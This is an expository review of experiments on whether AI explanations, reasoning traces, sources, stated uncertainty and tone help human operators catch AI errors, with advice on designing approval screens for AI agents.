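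Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school logic questions. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words that led to the answer scored 88%. Adding explanations to the confidence scores did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

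That average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to help when the AI was right, but it hurt when the AI was wrong on the beer reviews and the logic questions. On the book reviews, it improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes on their own. The explanations for the logic questions came from a preparation book, but the book did not defend wrong options, so a researcher wrote a supporting argument for each. When the AI was wrong, participants might therefore read a competent case for the wrong answer.

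*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people neither more accurate nor more confident. In the experiment, 300 people predicted either a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw a rule that explained it. The prediction alone improved accuracy on income, and adding the rule did not significantly improve it further (p = 0.28). Neither improved accuracy on reoffending. People who saw the rule also didn't follow the AI more often, so explanations don't always raise acceptance. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanation.

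A completely faithful explanation can do harm. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a formula that added a fixed amount for each feature, including $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the prices it produced. People who saw a short version of the formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they followed its prices no more closely on ordinary apartments, where following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

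The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. Participants who had seen the model's formula corrected the price less than those who had not, both in the first experiment and in a second with 750 new people. The formula let participants check how the model had calculated the price, but not whether a buyer would pay that much.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a one-sentence note pointing out unusual apartments, and the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared.

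Later work has not overturned these results. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested three kinds of explanation with 274 people: explanations based on important features, on similar examples, and on both. None improved reliance compared with advice without explanations. People who saw explanations that included examples accepted wrong advice more often, even though these explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand.

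The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, and combinations did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. The AI's explanations made no significant difference. This result averages over many kinds of explanation, so it does not rule out a benefit from the minority that people can check.

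### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared explanations on two very different tasks. In one, people worked out the pattern in a grid of shapes and chose the missing panel from eight options. In the other, they answered law-school logic questions.

In the first study, 27 master's students answered each visual puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected a specialised model's answer.

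| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. Reading the explanation then raised their confidence (p = 0.010) without improving their accuracy (p = 0.960). It also didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation.

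This is some of the most direct evidence that explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions, but the effect and the study are both small. The study also had no group that answered a third time without an explanation, and people may become slightly surer of an answer just by considering it again.

A second study gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each and used an AI that was right on six. People who worked alone scored 24.6%. With the AI's answers, scores were between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the AI assigned to each option made no significant difference.

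Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, which is how often people chose the right answer when the AI had given a wrong one. People recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors (about 13 of 80) with written explanations and 37.5% (30 of 80) with probabilities. The difference across the displays was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different models, on puzzles that the researchers had selected separately for each, so the errors in the probability group may have been easier to spot.

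Explanations worked much better on the logic questions. Another 80 people answered ten questions each with help from GPT-5, which again answered six correctly.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

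GPT-5's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points, about 16 from accepting more of the AI's right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. Greater readiness to accept advice can't fully explain the gain, since people also corrected more errors. GPT-5's explanations were the only display that made people more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

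The accuracy result is statistically clear even with only 20 people per display. The recovery result is less certain because the paper gives the same test statistic for both results, which is probably a copying error.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations helped with logic and not with shapes because the form of an explanation has to suit the task. By this account, a reader can easily check a sentence about an argument by comparing it directly with the argument on the screen. Checking a sentence about a grid of shapes is harder because the reader has to turn the words back into positions, sizes and counts.

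That account is reasonable, but the two tasks differed in more than the medium. For the logic questions, the researchers asked GPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option, so people could compare the reasoning for each. For the puzzles, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for three or four lines on only its preferred option. The models also differed in ability. Claude sometimes miscounted the shapes, and the researchers had to add the counts to its instructions.

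The participants' English may also have affected the results. They were science and engineering students, paid in Israeli shekels, who answered an American exam in English, so some may have been reading in a second language. The researchers required sufficient English but did not test it. A plain restatement of each option could help such readers without exposing any errors in the AI's reasoning.

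Other experiments with law-school logic questions suggest that written explanations alone are not enough to improve accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries of GPT-5's reasoning did not improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues found no gain from written arguments. Cohen and colleagues used Bansal and colleagues' arguments as their expert explanations, which improved accuracy far less than GPT-5's explanations did. The arguments made a case for one option, whereas GPT-5 was instructed to describe how each option related to the question. The best guess is that people benefited from having the options assessed side by side. Testing that would require comparing the effects of the same model's explanations of one option and of all of them.

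### When the operator knows something the AI does not

In all these tasks, the person and the AI had the same information, but the office manager may also know that the accountant has left the firm. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether showing people an AI's reasoning makes them more or less likely to use what only they know.

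In one experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. For each candidate, they saw scores for education and experience, made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw none of the AI's reasoning, while the others saw either one paragraph of it or a longer version. After 20 candidates, participants began to see a third score, for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the others in the formula for the correct decision. The researchers told participants that the AI never had this score. They had designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people without the personality score but less accurate than people with it.

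| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI before the extra score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI after the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group used the new information, agreed with the AI less, and made better decisions. But those who saw reasoning moved away from the AI less, and their accuracy improved significantly less (p = 0.042 for short reasoning and p = 0.002 for long). This happened even though participants had already committed to their own answer and knew exactly what the AI was missing.

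"Crowds out" is a strong phrase for the result, since people who saw reasoning kept between 82% and 89% of the benefit. Part of the loss may also have occurred because reasoning slightly improved decisions on the first 20 candidates, when agreeing with the AI was good policy, which left less room to improve. The difference in agreement rates is harder to explain this way. Once people had more information than the AI, those who saw its reasoning still agreed with it about four percentage points more often than those who did not.

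The reasoning in this experiment was also more one-sided than a raw trace. Chen, Gao and Liang took traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a model rewrite them. For the long version, they told the model to give three reasons supporting the decision, written as if the AI were still thinking it through. For the short version, they told it to avoid any conclusion such as "difficult to decide". Participants therefore saw little of the doubt that might have prompted them to rely on the personality score. But a commercial summary may well be just as one-sided.

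The argument in one of the example texts is that the company had turned down a candidate with better education and the same experience. This is true, and participants could confirm it from the past decisions they had studied, but it leaves out personality. Checking the AI's statements one by one does not catch this kind of error, because the problem is a fact missing from the AI's reasoning.

The researchers had already told participants what the AI didn't know, so the experiment could not test whether a rationale helps by alerting operators to those gaps. It is still unclear whether that benefit outweighs a rationale's tendency to make operators agree with the AI. A plain list of the information the AI used might provide the same benefit without the argument.

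### How to judge checkability in a given job

An organisation can get a rough answer in an afternoon, using past cases and someone who does the job.

1. **Collect about 20 past recommendations, with the rationales that operators would see.** At least half should be recommendations that turned out to be wrong, because the aim is to learn whether the text exposes mistakes.
2. **In each wrong case, look for a statement that gives the mistake away.** "This is the latest version" is one if a newer file exists. If every statement is true, as it could be when the accountant has left, no amount of careful reading will reveal the error.
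3. **Find the record that would confirm or refute that statement.** It has to be something other than the AI's own account, such as the original email. If there is no such record, or the operator lacks the knowledge to interpret it, treat the statement as uncheckable.
4. **Time the check, then time the same task without the AI.** If the two take about as long, the maze experiments suggest that the rationale will not reduce overreliance. Compare the checking time with the time operators really have when forty requests are waiting.
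5. **Ask whether the check settles the decision.** Confirming the address shows that the file will reach the accountant, but not that it is the right file. If the AI is choosing between options, the operator needs evidence about the ones it rejected.
6. **List what operators often know that the AI cannot see.** Staff changes, phone calls and interviews are common examples. Then see whether the display makes clear that the AI did not take them into account.

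If the operator can catch most of the known mistakes in a realistic amount of time, the rationale is worth a proper trial. If the checks work but take too long, linking each claim to its source may be enough. If most of the mistakes can't be detected from the text, rewriting the rationale won't help, and the organisation should consider having someone make the decision independently and comparing the results.

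## Second question: how much of the reasoning to show

A rationale can include the statement that reveals a mistake and still not help the operator, because it is in the middle of a page the operator doesn't read. Before language models wrote out their reasoning, researchers ran experiments with unmanned vehicles in which they varied how much of an agent's reasoning to display. One person might supervise a drone, a ground robot and their own vehicle while also watching for threats, so reading each extra line on the screen took attention from another task.

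### Supervising unmanned vehicles

Much of this work uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort what an interface can show about an agent into three levels:

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
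- Level 3 is what it expects to happen: the likely outcome, the chance of success and how uncertain the prediction is.

For the office manager's agent, level 1 would be "send the third-quarter forecast to the accountant". Level 2 would be the reasons shown above the Approve button, and level 3 might be a note that the address is probably current but the email can't be recalled.

The levels come from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, then understands it, then projects what will happen next, with each stage building on the one before. Chen and colleagues instead treat their levels as separate kinds of information, so an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons. They also don't expect transparency to raise trust, since an operator who sees more of an unreliable agent's workings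 should trust it less.

They also add an outcome that a four-cell table of right and wrong advice leaves out, in which an operator correctly rejects bad advice but replaces it with something equally bad. For example, the manager might stop the forecast from going to the accountant who has left, then send it to the wrong colleague, and an approval screen would record this as a mistake caught.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, varied the level of transparency while people gave orders to several unmanned vehicles. According to Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, an earlier report by Mercado's team found that access to an agent's reasoning helped operators calibrate their trust without slowing their responses or adding to their workload. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On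 Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports similar results from two studies of interfaces built on the three-level model. More transparency helped performance without necessarily increasing workload. Trust rose with transparency at first, but stopped rising once the interface also displayed uncertainty.

The evidence so far favours showing more reasoning, but two experiments by Wright and colleagues complicate that conclusion. In the first, 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city in three half-hour missions, while also scanning camera feeds for threats. When a hazard appeared on the map, an agent called RoboLeader proposed a detour, which the person accepted or rejected. Of its 18 proposals, 12 were right and 6 wrong. A commander reported whether each hazard was real or had cleared, in messages mixed with irrelevant ones, so an attentive person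 could catch every wrong proposal.

Twenty people saw only the proposal. Another twenty also saw a reason, such as a potential roadside bomb. The rest saw the proposal, the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the information. The d′ figures in the table come from applying the earlier formula to each group's average acceptance rates.

| | Proposal only | With a reason | With a reason and its age |
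|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right proposals rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| d′ | 1.36 | 2.21 | 1.68 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

A few words of explanation cut the number of wrong proposals people accepted by almost two-thirds, with hardly any increase in needless rejections. This is one of the clearest cases of a rationale helping people tell right proposals from wrong ones, rather than changing how readily they accept proposals in general. The explanation probably helped because people who knew the detour was about a bomb also knew which of the commander's messages to look for.

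Adding the age of the information undid more than two-thirds of that gain. Wright and colleagues suggest that people were overloaded, or that they didn't know what to make of a four-hour-old report and so deferred to the agent. Their data fit the second account better, because the age took up only a few characters and the people who saw it reported less time pressure and less frustration than those who saw the reason alone. The harm probably came from one ambiguous detail, so the experiment is weak evidence against longer explanations in general.

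The group that caught the most mistakes also gave the agent its lowest ratings for trust and usability, so a company that chose among these three displays by survey would have rejected the one that worked best for catching mistakes.

In the second experiment, another 60 people saw hazards on both the original route and the detour. RoboLeader's messages were also longer and listed each hazard and its weight in the recommendation. This time the amount of reasoning made no significant difference. People accepted an average of 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 wrong proposals, in the same order as the table.

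The fuller map in the second experiment seems mostly to have made people stricter, though Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from badly chosen reasoning. Among people who saw only the proposal, wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 in the first experiment to 1.00 in the second, while needless rejections rose from 0.85 to 3.75. Their total score fell from 14.1 to 13.2 out of 18, and their d′ barely rose, from 1.36 to 1.46. The fuller map also gave people two routes to compare, which is a harder decision.

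### Summaries and full traces from language models

RoboLeader's reasons fit on a line or two, but a language model's reasoning can run to pages, so the choice of length matters more. The main evidence comes from the logic-problem experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. Participants had a chat window and were required to consult the AI at least once per question. The AI was right on exactly half the questions.

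| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in each answer (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Confidence discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |
| Average duration of the study | 43 minutes | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |

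Fernandes and colleagues predicted before the experiment that both kinds of reasoning would raise scores and that summaries would give people the most accurate view of their own performance, but neither prediction held. The null result for summaries is fairly precise. The published averages imply a 95% confidence interval for their effect on scores from a loss of about 0.4 questions in ten to a gain of about 0.2, so summaries are unlikely to help enough to interest an employer, at least on this task.

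Summaries may have changed how much people relied on the AI even though the score stayed the same. When an AI is right half the time, someone who accepts more of its answers, whether right or wrong, gains on some questions and loses about as much on others. The score could therefore be about 6.1 whether people ignored the summaries or were persuaded by them to accept more answers of both kinds.

People who saw the full trace overestimated their scores by 2.44 questions, compared with 1.74 for those who saw only the answer. The two groups' estimates were almost the same, at 7.91 and 7.92, so the gap was larger because the trace readers did worse and didn't notice. Confidence in individual answers also did not differ significantly. Fernandes and colleagues describe the result as the trace inflating people's view of themselves, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that reasoning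 made people feel surer of their own answers. Cohen and colleagues did find that effect, on a small scale, with visual puzzles.

It is hard to say how much the trace itself lowered the score, because two other things changed with it. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, while the other two displays used GPT-5, a larger model. The researchers chose questions on which both models scored five out of ten, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote and how convincing their mistakes were. The interface also hid the final answer behind a button until the trace had finished, whereas summaries and answers appeared together. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so if anything it would have raised scores with the trace. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and anyone who never pressed the button had to work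 out the AI's answer from a long, meandering trace.

Full traces did better in Palod and colleagues' much smaller experiment, where participants mostly could not solve the problems themselves. By contrast, many adults could solve the logic questions. A trace may help a reader who has no other way to judge the answer and distract one who could have worked it out, though nobody has tested this directly.

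About 35% of trace readers described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% of summary readers. Only 21% of trace readers said they worked out an answer first and then compared it with the AI's, compared with 29% of summary readers. One trace reader in ten called the text a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it. Even so, the three groups rated their workload almost the same, so the problem would not have shown up in a workload survey.

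### Why one explanation in prose helped and another did not

The result for summaries differs sharply from that of Cohen and colleagues, who found that explanations by GPT-5 raised accuracy on similar questions by 24 percentage points, or 2.4 questions in ten. That is roughly ten times the largest gain compatible with Fernandes and colleagues' data. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people per display, so their estimate may well be too high, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, and several differences in design might.

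The difference in content is the one a designer can act on. Cohen and colleagues' explanations covered every option, whereas a reasoning summary condenses the reasoning behind the model's own answer and may include little about the options the model rejected.

The two groups also differed in how well they did with the answer alone. Cohen and colleagues' participants accepted only 62.5% of the AI's right answers and scored below the AI. The corresponding group in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment scored 62% with an AI that was right 50% of the time, so they were already doing better than the AI. If the only effect of an explanation were to make sceptical people accept good advice, it would have helped Cohen and colleagues' participants much more. That effect can't fully account for the results, because Cohen and colleagues' participants also corrected more of the AI's mistakes.

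Language may also have mattered, since 521 of Fernandes and colleagues' 559 participants were native English speakers, while some of Cohen and colleagues' students may not have been. Finally, Fernandes and colleagues picked wrong answers that both of their models had given. Such mistakes may be unusually attractive to people and harder to expose in a summary.

An organisation whose AI chooses between alternatives has more reason to show operators a line on each alternative than a longer explanation of the AI's choice, at least until someone compares the two directly. There is little reason to add length in support of a single conclusion, and in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment the longer text did slightly worse than a single paragraph.

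### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

Reasoning of a given length can still take different forms. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six of them with 50 people, whom they recruited in university classes. GPT-5 wrote every version, using a different prompting method for each:

- a direct answer, with little or no prompting to explain
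- a plain step-by-step solution
- a solution chosen by majority vote among five attempts, with the level of agreement
- a plan, followed by its execution
- a series of smaller questions, each answered in turn
- a general template for this type of problem, then its application

The problems covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions. Lim and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, then added a single error to some of the texts, such as a wrong sum or a false premise. Each participant saw six versions of one problem, some of them with an error, and had to identify the wrong step or say there was none.

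| Format | Favourite overall | Correct text wrongly flagged | Planted error located | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

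Plans were the most popular format, but people located the error in only 57.1% of the plans that had one, compared with 95.5% of the plain step-by-step solutions. They also reported nonexistent errors in about a fifth of correct plans and correct sets of smaller questions. The formats they considered best for confidence in a decision matched their results even less. Sixteen of the 50 participants chose plans, 15 chose smaller questions, and only 4 chose plain steps.

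Lim and colleagues conclude that structure can make reasoning look easier to check than it is. This is a fair reading for plans, but the case is much weaker for smaller questions, since people located 90.5% of the errors in them, almost as many as in plain steps. The false-alarm rates are inconclusive because the difference between them amounts to about three judgments. They would match 2 false alarms in 26 correct plain solutions and 5 in 24 correct sets of smaller questions.

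The gap in locating errors between plans and plain steps is too large to be explained by the number of participants. It could still come from the choice of errors, because each of these formats had only six faulty texts, and one well-hidden mistake in a plan would lower the result for plans. The comparison with smaller questions and templates is even less precise, since only those two formats included errors in the factual questions. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests for any of these differences.

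Their task also differs from an operator's, because participants saw several versions of the same solution and could find an error by noticing where the versions disagreed. The texts were about four steps long, so the format that worked best is much closer to a solution a teacher writes on a board than to a raw trace. Together with the poor result for gpt-oss-20b's traces, this suggests that people check reasoning best when it comes as a few steps in order, without a trace's false starts or an added outline.

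### Showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or on request

Another way to control how much reasoning is shown is to let the operator decide. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people ask a simulated chatbot six factual questions and then accept or reject its answers. One group saw the rationale with the answer. Another saw it after a short delay proportional to its length. The last group had to press a button to see it.

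People accepted 89% of answers when the rationale appeared immediately, 95% when it was delayed and 88% when they had to request it. Trust and confidence barely differed, and none of the differences was significant. With 22 or 23 people per group, the study is too small to support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that people care less about how reasoning is presented than about how reliable it is. The published averages are compatible with a delay raising acceptance by as much as 15 percentage points, or lowering it slightly. The paper also doesn't report how many people in the on-request group ever pressed the button to see the rationale, so the lack of a significant effect in that group is hard to interpret.

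Sun and colleagues also varied the content of the rationale, which did have effects. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate flaw, which lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%. In the paper's example, the rationale is flawed but the answer is right. Asked whether Miami is on the West Coast, the chatbot correctly answers no, but its rationale places Miami in California before noting that the city is on the Atlantic. If the other questions followed this pattern, the flaws led people to reject right answers.

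A long trace is likely to contain wrong turns that the model later corrected, such as the wrong file that the office manager's agent opened first. An operator who reads far enough to find one may reject a good proposal, which is a drawback of showing more of the reasoning.

A single sentence at the end of the rationale had a larger effect than the rationale's timing. People accepted 96% of answers when the chatbot added that it was confident in its reasoning, 91% when it added nothing and 84% when it expressed doubt. Their confidence in their own decisions also rose, from 5.31 out of 7 with a doubtful sentence to 5.96 with a confident one. The researchers assigned these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound. Sun and colleagues also write that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale, but every group in their experiment saw a rationale.

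### What speaks for each choice

Showing no reasoning makes sense when operators can judge a proposal as quickly as they could read an explanation of it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the people who already knew the answer did best without any explanation, although there were few of them. A manager still has to see the facts, such as which file is going to which address. Leaving out the reasons also carries a risk. In the first convoy experiment, people who saw no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong proposals, even though the information that would have shown the errors was on the same screen.

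A summary is quick to read, and for most commercial models it is the only form of reasoning available. But operators like summaries and trust the system more without making better decisions, so the failure is hard to notice. A generic summary, such as a paragraph saying that the model reviewed the relevant files, is therefore a poor default. The convoy experiment suggests a better default, which is a single line naming the fact the proposal depends on, so that the operator knows what to look up. For example, "Latest version, saved Monday 16:10" gives the manager something to compare with their own copy.

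Full traces suit people with time and expertise, such as an engineer who wants to know why an agent chose the wrong file. They may include doubts that a summary would drop. But they are too demanding for routine approvals, where readers skim or delegate, and those who read closely may be distracted by errors that never affected the result. The best evidence that full traces lower performance is confounded, so an organisation with unusual operators or short traces might reasonably try them, but it should not expect longer text to make people more careful.

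An expandable trace, with one line on the screen and the rest behind a button, seems a natural compromise. Fernandes and colleagues note that ChatGPT typically shows reasoning this way, but they left the format out of their experiment to keep the design simple, and Sun and colleagues' study is too small to support much of a conclusion about it. The format is therefore among the least tested, though it is one of the most familiar. Operators who don't need the trace can ignore it, which is a fair reason to choose this format. Its weakness is that people open a trace when they have doubts, and an operator who is about to approve a wrong request usually has none. Software can easily record how often operators open the trace, and whether they do so more often for wrong proposals than for right ones. If they open it for one request in fifty, they decide the other forty-nine from the one line above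 the button, so that line has to be good enough by itself.

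## What to add to the reasoning, and when to show it

A developer can supplement the line of reasoning above the Approve button with a link to the evidence, a statement of uncertainty or the case against the proposal, or can withhold the advice until the operator has thought about the request alone. Most of these changes are easy to build, but research supports some of them much better than others.

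### Sources

A link makes checking easier because the operator no longer has to find the evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI system answered each question too, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, some with a paragraph of explanation, some with three web links and some with both. The d′ and overall accuracy in the table are calculated from the published rates.

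| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

The negative d′ values arose because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers tended to look more plausible than its right ones.

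Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. The increase for wrong answers was under 5 points and, taken alone, could be chance. The increase in confidence is less likely to be chance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation felt about half a point more confident than people who saw only the answer, although fewer than one in five of those who saw an explanation answered correctly.

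Sources improved decisions, raising acceptance of the AI's right answers by 6 points and cutting acceptance of its wrong ones by 10. But they also raised confidence when the AI was wrong, almost as much as explanations did, so some of that extra confidence was undeserved.

Most people (189 of 308) never opened a link. When people did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose for themselves whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. And 37% is low for people who had just opened a relevant and mostly accurate page. A link should probably lead to the sentence that settles the question, not to the top of a long article.

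Adding an explanation to the sources weakened their benefit. People accepted 68% of wrong answers with sources alone and 77% with both. Kim and colleagues suggest placing the sources above the explanation. The links in their study were all real, but language models can invent sources. For an agent, it is therefore safer if the surrounding software builds the link from the email or file the agent opened.

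### Contradictions left in the text

In the same experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

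Without an explanation, people accepted about 73% of the wrong answers, so a visible contradiction did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. The comparison also rests on three particular questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject good advice. Sun and colleagues' example of the chatbot that placed Miami in California suggests this happens.

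Kim and colleagues propose software that detects and highlights contradictions. A more immediate lesson is to be careful about having a second model rewrite the agent's reasoning for readability, because it may remove the contradiction that would have alerted the manager.

### Stated uncertainty and length

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which helps predict whether the answer is right, but its usual explanation conveys little of this information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read an AI's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. The models' probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so about 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance.

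The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. The median length was between 64 and 115 words for long explanations and between 24 and 34 for short ones, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People grew more confident in the AI's answer as the text got longer, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

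The phrases strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure" and highest after "I am sure". This fits earlier work, summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026), in which first-person expressions of doubt reduced reliance on AI answers. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the phrase happened to match the model's probability, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

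But their final answers were no more accurate, because the questions were too hard for them. When they overrode the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing which answers to doubt does not help someone who can't come up with better ones. The office manager is better off, because if a note marks the address as uncertain, they can look up that request in the mailbox. A statement of uncertainty is therefore most useful next to a link, or a button that sends the request to someone who can check it.

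Wording that expresses confidence or doubt has to be based on a measured probability, because participants in Sun and colleagues' study responded to confident or doubtful closing sentences that were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. A model that writes "I am confident" by default will have the same effect on operators.

### Tone and persuasion

Confident wording can also make readers less likely to report a flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgment each: an image, a short scenario, an AI's verdict and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest skipped a critical step, contradicted itself or invented a detail. The researchers worded each piece of reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone and asked participants whether it contained an error.

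People flagged 69% of the texts with contradictions, 66% of those with invented details and only 39% of those with omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound texts. A rationale that leaves out the accountant's departure contains an omission, the flaw people flagged least often.

Confident wording cut the odds of flagging an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If 60% of readers would flag a neutral text, about 48% would flag the confident version. Park and colleagues interpret this to mean that readers scrutinized the confident text less. But their analysis pools sound and flawed texts, so readers may have become less willing to call anything an error.

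Park and colleagues found no clear effect of tone on agreement with the verdict or on trust, whereas Sun and colleagues found that a confident sentence raised acceptance. Sun and colleagues asked questions with factual answers, while participants in the Park study could rely on their own moral views.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

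Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts also slowed decisions and made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Timing started only after the whole text had appeared, so any delay was in addition to the time spent reading. Participants also had an advantage that few operators have, because they learned after every decision whether they had been right. There is no good reason to ask a model to write persuasively for the person who is supposed to check it.

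### The case against the proposal

A counterargument gives the operator something specific to look for, but it may also just make them warier of everything. That seems to be most of what happened when Palod and colleagues added objections to a one-sided explanation. Si and colleagues had already tried presenting arguments on both sides of a claim to reduce overreliance in fact-checking in 2024, but their study, with 16 people per condition, was too small to settle whether this works.

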